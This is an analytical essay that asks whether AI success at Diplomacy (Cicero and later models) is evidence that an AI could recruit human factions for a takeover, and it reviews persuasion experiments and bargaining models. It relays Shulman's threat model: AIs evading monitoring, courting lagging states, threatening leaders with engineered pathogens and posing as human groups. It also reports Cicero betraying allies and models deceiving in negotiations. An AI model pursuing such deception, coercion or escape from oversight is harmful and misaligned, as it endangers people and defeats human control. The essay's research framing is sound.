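# How alliances in the game of Diplomacy differ from an AI recruiting human allies in reality

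## What is Diplomacy, and why compare it with an AI seeking human allies?

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954 and published it in 1959. It has no dice and almost no luck. Players get ahead by persuading others to help them, and a player who wants to win outright usually has to betray someone who helped. Meta, the company behind Facebook, has described it as a cross between Risk, poker and the television show Survivor.

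*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an AI program from Meta that combines a language model with a planning system. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game in an online league. Earlier AI programs became known for playing chess, Go and poker, where opponents have nothing useful to say to each other, but Cicero had to get strangers to cooperate with it. Some people therefore take it as a hint that a hostile AI could one day win over groups of humans. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the game resembles that situation.

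### The rules

Each player commands one of seven Great Powers: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary (Austria for short), Russia or Turkey. The players assign the powers at random, and nothing else in the game depends on chance. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. These count towards victory, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned. The powers therefore start close to equal, and according to Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, no player begins able to eliminate another.

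A player who holds 18 centres at the end of an autumn turn wins. A power that starts with three centres needs fifteen more, and only twelve are neutral, so even a player who took every neutral centre would still have to take three from other players. A game can also end without a sole winner. All the players who still hold centres may agree to share a draw equally, or the group may stop at a set year or hour and count centres.

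Each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn, and both begin with negotiation. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows half an hour for this before the first turn and fifteen minutes before every later one. Players meet in twos and threes to bargain, threaten, spread rumours and make promises. In the standard game, which players call full-press Diplomacy, they may say anything, and no agreement is binding under the rules, even a written one. Each player then secretly writes an order for each unit, and everyone reveals their orders at once, so players have to commit before learning whether their allies kept their word.

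Players negotiate mostly about support. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a unit cannot dislodge another on its own. A nearby unit can give up its own move to add one to the strength of an attacker or defender, including another player's unit. The larger force wins, and if the forces are equal, the units stay where they are. An attack on the supporting unit usually cancels its support, even if the attack fails. An order to support a move must name that exact move. Allies therefore have to tell each other in advance where they will move, which gives a traitor the information most useful for a betrayal.

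In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) call the game zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always another's loss. Yet nobody can do well in it alone. The rules allow lying, but a player who lies all the time runs out of people willing to help. Bakhtin and colleagues thought the game was hard for an AI because it has to build trust with people whom the rules encourage to trust no one.

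### One turn, played three ways

A turn in the rulebook's sample game shows how much can depend on one ally. In autumn 1902, Turkey wants Rumania, a supply centre occupied by a Russian fleet. Turkey attacked it in the spring from Bulgaria, with support from a fleet in the Black Sea, but failed, two against three, because two Russian armies supported the defender. Now Turkey attacks again with the same two units and also sends an army from Armenia against Sevastopol, which cancels the support from there. A Russian army in Galicia still supports Rumania, so the attack is two against two, and a tie goes to the defender.

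Austria can break the tie. Renegade Game Studios leaves the conversations out of its sample game, so suppose the Austrian player has promised Turkey that the army in Serbia will support the attack and the army in Vienna will attack Galicia.

| What Austria does | Strength at Rumania | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise in full | 3 against 1 | Turkey takes Rumania, and the Russian fleet, with nowhere to retreat, leaves the board |
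| Stays out of it | 2 against 2 | Nothing moves |
| Attacks Bulgaria from Serbia, with support from its fleet in Greece | 2 against 2 | The Turkish army fails to leave Bulgaria, and Austria destroys it there, two against one |

The first row shows the sample game as printed, and the other two follow from the same rules. Either half of the promise would have been enough to give Turkey the province. In the third row, the Turkish player loses an army and a supply centre, and finds out only when everyone reads the orders aloud. No referee steps in, so Austria is punished only if the other players choose to retaliate next spring.

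Cicero committed some betrayals of this kind in real games. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case that Park and colleagues had found in the program's game records. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, assured England that it would help defend that sea, and then told Germany that England believed it.

### Shulman's argument

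The game is supposed to support the worry that an AI could recruit human factions and use them to take over. A faction is any group of people that can act together, such as a state, company, party or armed movement. An AI recruits a faction by getting it to act for the AI's ends, whether or not the faction knows whom it serves. Takeover means that an AI, or several together, gains power that humans can no longer reverse. Carl Shulman, who has researched the risks of advanced AI for many years, has given a detailed account of how recruitment could lead to takeover, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on it in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a long interview from 2023.

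Shulman's story starts after a failure of computer security. AIs that want power have gained control of the servers they run on, and the software that should monitor and correct them no longer does. If they can wait, they hardly need allies, because people will keep building robots and weapons for them until an automated army ignores an order. Recruiting allies matters more if they act early, perhaps because newer AIs would otherwise replace them or because someone might discover them. At that stage they are very intelligent but have very little physical power, and people could still destroy the servers.

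The AIs' main asset is technology. Shulman expects that countries behind in AI would give a lot for access to the most advanced systems, especially if the great powers already distrust one another. The AIs could approach a state on bad terms with the rest of the world, such as North Korea, or a great power that has fallen behind, such as China or Russia if the United States and its allies lead. The state would supply infrastructure and workers to build robots and server farms, which the AIs would control. In return, it would get the means to catch up. Shulman grants that trust would be a problem. The AIs could reduce this problem by handing over some things whose value the state can check immediately, and by pointing out that if it declines, the leaders will pull further ahead or another government will take the deal.

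The AI could also add threats to its offer. A biological weapon needs far less equipment than a nuclear one, and in Shulman's view, an AI that could kill most of humanity with a designed pathogen would negotiate like a superpower. It might also release a pathogen while holding the cure, so that everyone could see that those who surrendered survived. Patel asked whether a government wouldn't rather lose most of its population than lose all power to an AI. Shulman answered that the leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true but that they had no good way to check.

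Patel mainly doubted that any government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI build robot armies was sound strategy, and he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. He conceded that an AI might get around a refusal by posing as a human group, such as a crime syndicate that can't find anyone to rent it a server farm.

Shulman replied, "One might hope that," and then gave reasons not to count on it. The AIs could argue that they never chose the officials who govern them, that they are not intrinsically hostile, and that treating their partners well afterwards would require little of them. A faction that refuses would have to worry that others might accept. The AIs could promise to spare whoever cooperates, and could threaten leaders individually, since hacking would let them locate each leader. They would also argue and bargain better than any human. He thinks this requires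 nothing magical, because some human politicians and negotiators are already far more successful than others, and an AI could surpass the best of them while knowing much more about the people across the table. Patel gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades persuading southern segregationists that he was on their side, and as president did the opposite of what they had backed him to do.

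The argument about rivals seems the hardest part of this reply to dismiss. It relies on governments distrusting each other, which they already do, and does not require anyone to trust the AI very much. The claim about superhuman persuasion is weaker because it assumes that results keep improving as skill rises above the human range.

Shulman then argues that the recruits, pursuing their own advantage, could do much of the fighting needed to subjugate humanity. In the conquest of Mexico, most of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs were local. The AI could manage with few allies, since it needs fewer the more it strengthens each one. Shulman cites the two American-led wars against Iraq, where he recalls casualty ratios of around 100 to 1 in the opening battles, largely because the coalition's weapons were better aimed. AI might improve targeting further, or find the hidden submarines on which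 nuclear deterrence depends. A few allied states could soon become too dangerous to attack, so their industry could grow in safety.

When Patel brought up propaganda from a superhuman chatbot, Shulman also conceded that none of this was a magic weapon and that people put up a lot of resistance to persuasion. He treats persuasion as one of several tools, which might tip the balance. In Diplomacy, persuasion is almost the only way a player can influence another, apart from using the pieces on the board.

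### From the board to the world

Shulman bases this argument on history and the logic of bargaining, not on Diplomacy. Others have made the link to the game, mostly in passing. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, observed that a program can hold detailed conversations with all six opponents at once, which no human can. A commenter suggested that a future AI that had turned against people might likewise talk with everyone who matters, or everyone alive, at the same time. Another commenter objected that what Cicero had learned would not even transfer to other versions of Diplomacy, let alone to real life.

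Written out, the inference has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI has won allies in Diplomacy.
2. Diplomacy resembles the situation of an AI that seeks allies among real factions.
3. So an AI could win allies among real factions.

Even the first premise is disputed. Cicero's results seemed to show that it had mastered human-like communication, but *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, reports a study that cast doubt on this interpretation. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, though, because that premise treats a fact about a game as evidence about the world.

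Comparing Diplomacy with an AI seeking human allies is an argument from analogy. In such an argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it, a source resembles a target in known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the argument weakens as the two sides differ more and as we know less about either of them. In 1785 Thomas Reid reasoned that the other planets might well have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does. John Stuart Mill later put little weight on this argument because nobody knew enough about the planets to say whether those similarities had anything to do with life. An AI that recruits factions for a takeover is also a poorly understood target, because nobody has observed an attempt.

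The strength of the conclusion also matters. The claim that an AI could win over some faction needs much less support than the claim that it could win over enough factions to take over, and success at a board game is very thin evidence for the stronger claim.

Only relevant differences count, so it doesn't matter that the armies in Diplomacy are made of wood. A relevant difference can affect the second premise in either of two ways. One is by making the game uninformative. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the causes at work in the source of an analogy (here, the game) not be known to be missing from the target (the real case). Cicero's makers could draw on records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages. No such archive exists of factions bargaining with a hostile AI. If Cicero's ability to win allies came mostly from that archive, we can learn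 little from its success about an AI without one, and it would be sensible to return to whatever we believed before hearing about the game.

Other differences leave the comparison valid but bias its result. A difference favours the AI if it makes recruitment easier in reality than the game suggests, and humanity if it makes recruitment harder. To tell which, we can imagine changing only that feature of the game to match the world, and ask whether a player in the AI's seat would find it easier or harder to get help. If the program could talk to a million people instead of six, with no loss of quality, it would have more chances to find a willing partner, so that difference favours the AI. If the other players could turn down every alliance and carry on unharmed, as many governments could, getting help would be harder, so that difference favours humanity. This second difference is smaller for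 the lagging power in Shulman's story, because a state that expects a rival to overwhelm it is in something like the position of a Diplomacy player who needs an ally by next spring.

Both labels are relative to the game. If the game made recruitment look nearly certain, it can still be likely after allowing for a difference that favours humanity, and the AI can still have a poor chance even with a difference in its favour. Counting the differences on each side doesn't settle the matter, because a single large difference may outweigh several small ones. Philosophers have found no formula that turns a tally of similarities and differences into a measure of how strongly an analogy supports its conclusion.

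## How well have AI systems won over human players?

The inference from Diplomacy assumes that an AI has won allies in the game. Cicero won games, but a player can do that either by getting others to help or by choosing better moves for its armies and fleets. Evidence since 2022 suggests that Cicero was much better at choosing moves than at changing people's minds. Newer language models change people's opinions more effectively than expert humans do, at least in text, though changing opinions is not the same as getting people to act.

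### How Cicero decided what to say

Cicero used a planning system to choose moves and a language model to write messages. The language model was small by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on text from the internet and then on 12.9 million messages from human games. In every negotiation period, Cicero went through four steps and revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message.

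1. It predicted what each of the other players would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It planned the orders that would serve it best if those predictions were right.
3. It wrote a message to fit the plan. The language model received Cicero's own planned orders, together with the orders Cicero wanted from the other player. Cicero considered only requests that the other player might well go along with, and picked the one that was best for itself.
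4. It filtered out bad messages. Some were nonsense or contradicted the plan, and others would have hurt Cicero's position, for instance by warning a player of an attack.

Predicting the other players was difficult. A program that only copies moves from records of human games plays no better than the people it copies, and it can pick up accidental patterns. In earlier work on Diplomacy without messages, a program that learned only by playing against itself was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly against several humans, because it ignored the conventions that potential allies expected it to follow.

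Cicero's planner compromised between the two. It assumed that each player picks the strategy π that maximises

U(π) = V(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

V(π) is how well the strategy π should do against everyone else's, and τ is what this player would do after this conversation, as predicted from human records. D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much that departure counts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a player who has just promised support will keep the promise 80% of the time, judging by the records, and that breaking it would be worth 0.1 more on the planner's scale. With λ at 1, the predicted chance that the player keeps the promise is 78%. It falls to 60% with λ at 0.1, and to about 12% with λ at 0.03. Cicero therefore treated friendly orders as more likely after a friendly message, but a big enough gain from betrayal could cancel that effect. It had no separate step for deciding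 whether someone was lying.

Cicero used a very small λ of 0.003 for its own orders, so in this example it would break the promise. This helps explain how it could be "largely honest", as Bakhtin and colleagues put it, and still let allies down. Its messages reflected the orders it meant to give at the time, but if its plan then changed, it followed the new plan and gave very little weight to what it had promised.

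One test position shows how conversation affected Cicero's plans. Cicero, playing France, was fighting England and offered a truce. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and it pulled back its own fleet. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero expected an attack and struck first. When England agreed but also asked Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew only the fleet, since moving the armies would have exposed it. Cicero bargained sensibly about the current turn but did not consider how its words might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

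### The 2022 trial

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Its mean score was 25.8%, and theirs was 12.4%. The seven players in a game divide the score between them, so an average player gets about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

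The format probably suited a computer, because players had five minutes per turn to negotiate with up to six others and work out their orders. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and expected slower games, in which people negotiate in more detail, to be harder for it.

The trial did not compare Cicero with a silent version of itself, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of its lead came from its messages. Cicero must have got some cooperation, because a player whom all six others distrust rarely lasts long. But a player with excellent tactics may not need more help from allies than an ordinary player gets.

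### Did Cicero win by alliance or by tactics?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games, each with two to four paid human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres as Austria, where humans averaged 1.0, and 6.9 as Turkey, where humans averaged 1.1. Cicero and the humans were almost level as Italy.

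To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans from its records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the other player's final orders included the suggested move and the original plan did not. Humans succeeded with 21.1% of their suggestions to other humans, while Cicero succeeded with 10.9% of its suggestions to humans. Cicero was also hard to persuade, and only 8.6% of humans' suggestions to it succeeded.

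These figures are an imperfect measure of Cicero's skill. The human players knew a computer was playing and could usually work out which powers it controlled, so they may have ignored good advice because it came from a computer. The software that searched for suggestions looked back only one message, so it would miss an alliance that two players built over a long conversation. Cicero also wrote far more than people did. About 8% of messages contained a suggestion, which implies that Cicero changed roughly 60 human moves over the 24 games, while humans changed roughly 40 of each other's. There were more Ciceros than humans in these games, but the comparison shows that a less persuasive player can partly compensate by sending more messages.

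By a similar measure, Cicero kept its word slightly more often than people did, breaking a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. However, only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, so this difference deserves little weight.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. Three could send messages and four were silent. Depending on the game, the three could write freely, could send only messages about moves, or sent random messages taken from old games. The best of these, sending only messages about moves, added about 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true benefit may have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8 centres, about 14 times the estimated benefit of sending messages.

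That is good evidence that Cicero could do well without talking, but weaker evidence about how it deals with humans. Seven copies of the same program should be able to predict one another fairly well in silence, so they have less to gain from talking than a program and a stranger do.

Tactics and alliances are also hard to separate completely, because a move can itself be an offer. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a version without messages, players must guess each other's intentions from the board. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, Meta's program for that version, played. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who also worked on Cicero, observed that when Diplodocus played Germany, it would commit entirely to one alliance from the opening, which made "a strong pitch for its preferred alliance". Experienced humans learn to avoid such commitments, and Zijlstra is still uncomfortable copying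 this one in full. Some of these programs' apparent tactical skill may therefore be skill at making moves that others want to cooperate with. Humans didn't cooperate with the program that learned only from itself, which also suggests this.

Among humans, talking is associated with success. Li and colleagues had a language model label the messages in 4,000 human games for eight negotiation tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments. Players who used any of the eight in a given year tended to gain more centres that year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, so even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. After Li and colleagues allowed for how much each player wrote, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, but reassuring people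 and passing on information about third parties were associated with smaller ones.

Correlations like these cannot show that talk wins games. A good player may both plan better moves and write better messages. Success can also produce talk, because neighbours seek alliances with a growing player and have little to say to one they are about to eliminate. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres. The winners still used more of the tactics, most clearly at five or six centres. But two players with five centres can be in very different positions, and the comparison does not control for skill. Settling the question requires randomly varying what players can say while leaving their tactical skill unchanged, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did with copies of Cicero.

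A test with more recent language models also gives little sign that stronger players get ahead by negotiating. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models without special training for the game played France against six copies of the same smaller model. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than the Chinese model Kimi-K2 when players could not negotiate. When they could, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. If o3 had been ahead because of its diplomacy, negotiation should have widened the gap. Its lead may have shrunk because the promises it made in negotiation held it back. All the players were AIs, though, and humans might have responded differently.

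The argument's first premise therefore needs weakening. Cicero got enough cooperation from strangers to use its tactics, but nobody has shown that it was unusually good at getting cooperation.

### A game with more bargaining and less planning

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a game to make planning matter less and bargaining more. Four players compete on a map of 12 territories, under rules adapted from Risk. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players see only their own territories and the neighbouring ones. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages, and as in Diplomacy, promises are not binding. Players can also put troops on another player's territory to help that player.

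Forty students and faculty members from one university played 82 games, each with one human against three AI players drawn from a pool of six models. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with an AI player in the human's place. One set of replays used models drawn from the whole pool, which they call reference agents. The other used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026 that was among the strongest in the pool.

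| | Humans | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

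With four players, an average competitor would win 25% of the time. Humans and Gemini both did much better than that, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The paper reports two of these results inconsistently. It gives the human rate of closing deals as 73.5% in the introduction and appendix, but as 83.5% in the main results. The lower figure is probably right, since it appears twice, once with a margin of error. At either rate, humans closed fewer deals than the AIs. The abstract also describes humans as significantly less reliable partners than AI players. This is true for Gemini, but the gap between humans and the reference agents could be due to chance (p = 0.43), and the results section describes their reliability as comparable.

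AI players that kept their agreements could still be deceptive. O'Neill and colleagues had another model read the AI players' private reasoning, and it found deception in 20.2% of the reference agents' negotiations and 31.2% of Gemini's. When they told the AI players to deceive where necessary, deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0% of negotiations, and the share of games won rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. The players deceived in those games were all AIs.

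Gemini's victories also don't directly show how well an AI can win over people. Gemini played in the human's place, so its 44.6% shows that it could bargain with other AIs about as well as a person could. The games with a human are more informative. In those games, the AI players got people to agree to most deals, but people hardly ever promised them troops, while the AIs promised people troops in about a third of deals. An AI that wanted human allies would have gotten little help from these people.

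Negotiation mattered in this game. When O'Neill and colleagues barred one AI player from negotiating, its share of wins fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. This seems to conflict with the tiny benefit that Cicero got from talking to its copies, but here the barred player was alone while its three rivals went on making deals, and the game's designers had deliberately made clever planning less useful.

### Changing opinions in conversation

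Experiments on political persuasion test whether AI can change people's real opinions, outside any game. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran the largest set, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The most persuasive model not specially trained to persuade, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group.

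Some feared ways of making AI more persuasive had little effect. Giving a model information about the individual so that it could tailor its arguments added less than half a point on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to rely on facts and evidence, had a larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

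By 2026, AI was more persuasive than elite human debaters in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters still lost by 4.1 points after they had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at each point in their own conversations.

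The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across humans and AIs, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims.

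This suggests that Cicero's record may understate what a current model could do. Cicero imitated the short messages of human players, so it could not use the advantage that later models have. The finding also partly supports Shulman's claim about superhuman persuasion. AI has now passed the best humans in at least one form of persuasion, but it did so by moving opinion around 13 points instead of 8 or 9. The advantage may also shrink against a government whose staff can read slowly and check what they are told.

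Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared.

Political loyalties may be harder to shift than views on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points after about six minutes. This is only a loose comparison because the countries and questions differ, but recruiting a faction is more like getting someone to change sides than winning an argument about policy.

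### From opinion to action

An AI that recruits a faction needs its members to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation could produce action as well as agreement. AI models talked to people about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, and the researchers counted who then signed with a real name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other, compared with a control group.

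Those effects are large, but the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. A moderate link is still possible, because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight. Stronger evidence comes from the strategy of presenting facts about the issue, which was among the best at changing opinions but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of every strategy increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

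The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. This helps explain the gap, because someone can accept an argument and still need a reason to care enough to spend time or money on it, while someone who has agreed for years may need only a prompt to act.

AI persuasion also had a strong immediate effect on donations. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over a control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

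The actions in these experiments took little effort, and participants were paid to take part in the conversations. The effect was weaker when the petition researchers asked for a little more effort. They let people raise money for a cause by clicking a button up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one of the eight petitions.

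In Shulman's story, the recruits would have to supply workers and infrastructure for months and risk punishment or war. No experiment has involved commitments close to these. Diplomacy is nearer in one respect, because an ally who supports an attack gives up a move and may lose territory as a result, but that player can lose only a game. If the petition results carry over to larger commitments, which nobody has tested, an AI would do better to look for factions that already want what it offers, such as a state that has fallen behind in AI, than to convert its opponents. Even then, an official whom the AI had persuaded would still have to persuade colleagues who had never spoken to it, whereas each participant in these experiments decided alone whether to sign or donate.

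## What changes when the rules and the way to win are not fixed?

A faction that risked war or punishment to help an AI would want something substantial in return. Diplomacy players have little to offer each other beyond support, provinces and information. An AI in the real world could offer things that nobody has yet, such as a cure for a disease. The AI and the faction could also act in ways that no set of rules lists, and the faction might be content with much less than victory.

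### A total that can grow

Because standard Diplomacy is zero-sum, no agreement can make all seven players better off, as Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare Diplomacy*. Two players can gain together, but only at the expense of the other five. The same is true of draws in which the survivors split a fixed pot equally. Four survivors get a quarter each, but three of them would get a third each by eliminating the fourth.

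An AI that could speed up economic growth would not face this limit, because it could reward its allies without leaving other people with less. Suppose the world is worth 100, a faction holds 10% of it, and the AI offers the faction 15% of whatever the total becomes. If the total stays at 100, the faction's extra 5 and anything the AI takes for itself have to come from other people. If the total triples, the faction gets 45, and the AI could take 150 and still leave everyone else with 105, compared with 90 before.

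A growing total also reduces how much the faction needs to trust the AI. Suppose that a broken promise would leave the faction with nothing. Let p be the chance that the AI keeps its promise, A what the faction then gets, and R what it would have if it refused. Accepting is better on average if

p × A > R, or p > R / A

| What happens to the total | Faction's holding if it refuses (R) | Holding if the AI keeps its promise (A) | Trust needed |
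|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Triples, but only if the faction accepts | 10 | 45 | 22% |
| Doubles without the deal, triples with it | 20 | 45 | 44% |
| Triples either way | 30 | 45 | 67% |

These numbers are invented to illustrate what the argument depends on. Growth lowers the threshold from 67% to 22% only if the faction can't get that growth without the AI. If the world will triple in value anyway, the faction has three times as much to lose, and the threshold returns to 67%. Refusing may also be dangerous. If the faction thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will take the deal instead and leave the faction with nothing, R falls from 10 to 5. The threshold is then 11% if growth depends on the deal.

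In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman said he expects technological and economic change to speed up enormously around the time AI takeover becomes a real threat. If he is right, a country with its own obedient AI could refuse the offer and grow anyway. A country without one would be closer to the 22% case, which fits Shulman's view that lagging powers would be likely to accept.

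The calculation also assumes that the faction cares only about its average holding. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of slightly more than doubling it. If the faction values its holdings by their square root, so that each further unit matters less, it needs 47% trust when growth depends on the deal and 82% when the total is fixed. The outcome may also be much worse than losing all its holdings, because a takeover could kill the faction's members. If they count that as a loss of 100, the thresholds rise to 76% and 96%. So 22% is a low estimate of the trust needed by a faction that understands what a takeover could do to it.

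Unlike a cure, which is worth as much to its owner when everyone else has it too, a weapon is worth most when rivals don't have it. In this example, a faction that cares only about its share of the world's power would need 67% trust however large the total became. An AI that offers military superiority is therefore still playing something like Diplomacy.

### Would the AI do better by trading honestly?

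If growth makes an AI's offer more attractive, it may also give the AI a reason to keep its promises. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humanity and an AI with conflicting goals as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

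Dividing a fixed total gives the two sides only a fragile way to avoid fighting. Suppose humans promise not to delete the AI, and in return it works mostly for them, so that the two sides divide the 5,000 a lone attacker could get. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting. Humans will prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans satisfies both conditions. But if a lone attacker could get only 3,999, no split would satisfy both.

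Trade can increase the total available to both sides. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that people could, for example, trade computing power to an AI for a cancer cure. Both sides gain from each exchange, and Salib and Goldstein argue that over many years these gains should far exceed what either could seize by attacking now. A faction that could get a cure through ordinary trade would also have less reason to risk helping an AI take over.

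However, growth also makes conquest more valuable. Suppose an AI could get half of a total of 300 by trading, or could attempt a takeover with a 60% chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. Trade would bring it 150, and the attempt would bring it 180 on average. With a total of 100, the figures would be 50 and 60, so the attempt would be 20% better in both cases. Growth makes honesty the better choice only if peace produces something that a takeover would destroy. If the fighting ruined a third of the 300, the attempt would bring only 120 on average, so trading would be better.

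Salib and Goldstein focus on AIs of moderate power, which could do great harm but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people. They think the point at which an AI needs nothing from people may come later than many expect, because even an AI that was better than people at every task could gain by leaving some of the work to them.

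Experiments on current language models offer little guidance on how an AI would respond to larger stakes. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same number should not affect a player's choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes prisoner's dilemmas in which models received a score for how similar they were to the other player. Raising the benefits of cooperation made most of the models cooperate at lower similarity scores, while multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten made no qualitative difference. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models playing the dilemma repeatedly changed their behaviour substantially when only the scale of the payoffs changed, often in opposite directions.

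Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade has another weakness when applied to recruitment: it treats humanity as a single player. An exchange can benefit an AI and one faction while endangering everyone else. The deal in Shulman's story would benefit the state that accepted it and give the AI the physical power it lacked. An AI that intended to trade honestly and one preparing a takeover might make the same deals for a long time.

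### What happened when researchers changed Diplomacy's payoffs

Welfare Diplomacy, a variant designed by Mukobi and colleagues, keeps the board and the way units fight but changes the players' goal. Each winter, players receive one welfare point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of their units. A player with five centres and two units gets three points, and disbanding both units would raise this to five a year. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points of their own as possible. Nobody wins outright, and all seven players can do well at once.

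Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players. Each player starts with one home centre and takes a neutral one next to it. If all of them then disband their units in year k of a game that lasts T years, each finishes with 2T − k + 1 points. In a ten-year game, each gets 20 points if they disband in the first year and 11 if they wait until the last. Nobody gains by cheating alone, since the others can build new units and seize the cheater's centres. The proof fails if everyone disbands two years before the end, because a cheater can then seize undefended centres when it is too late for the others to retaliate.

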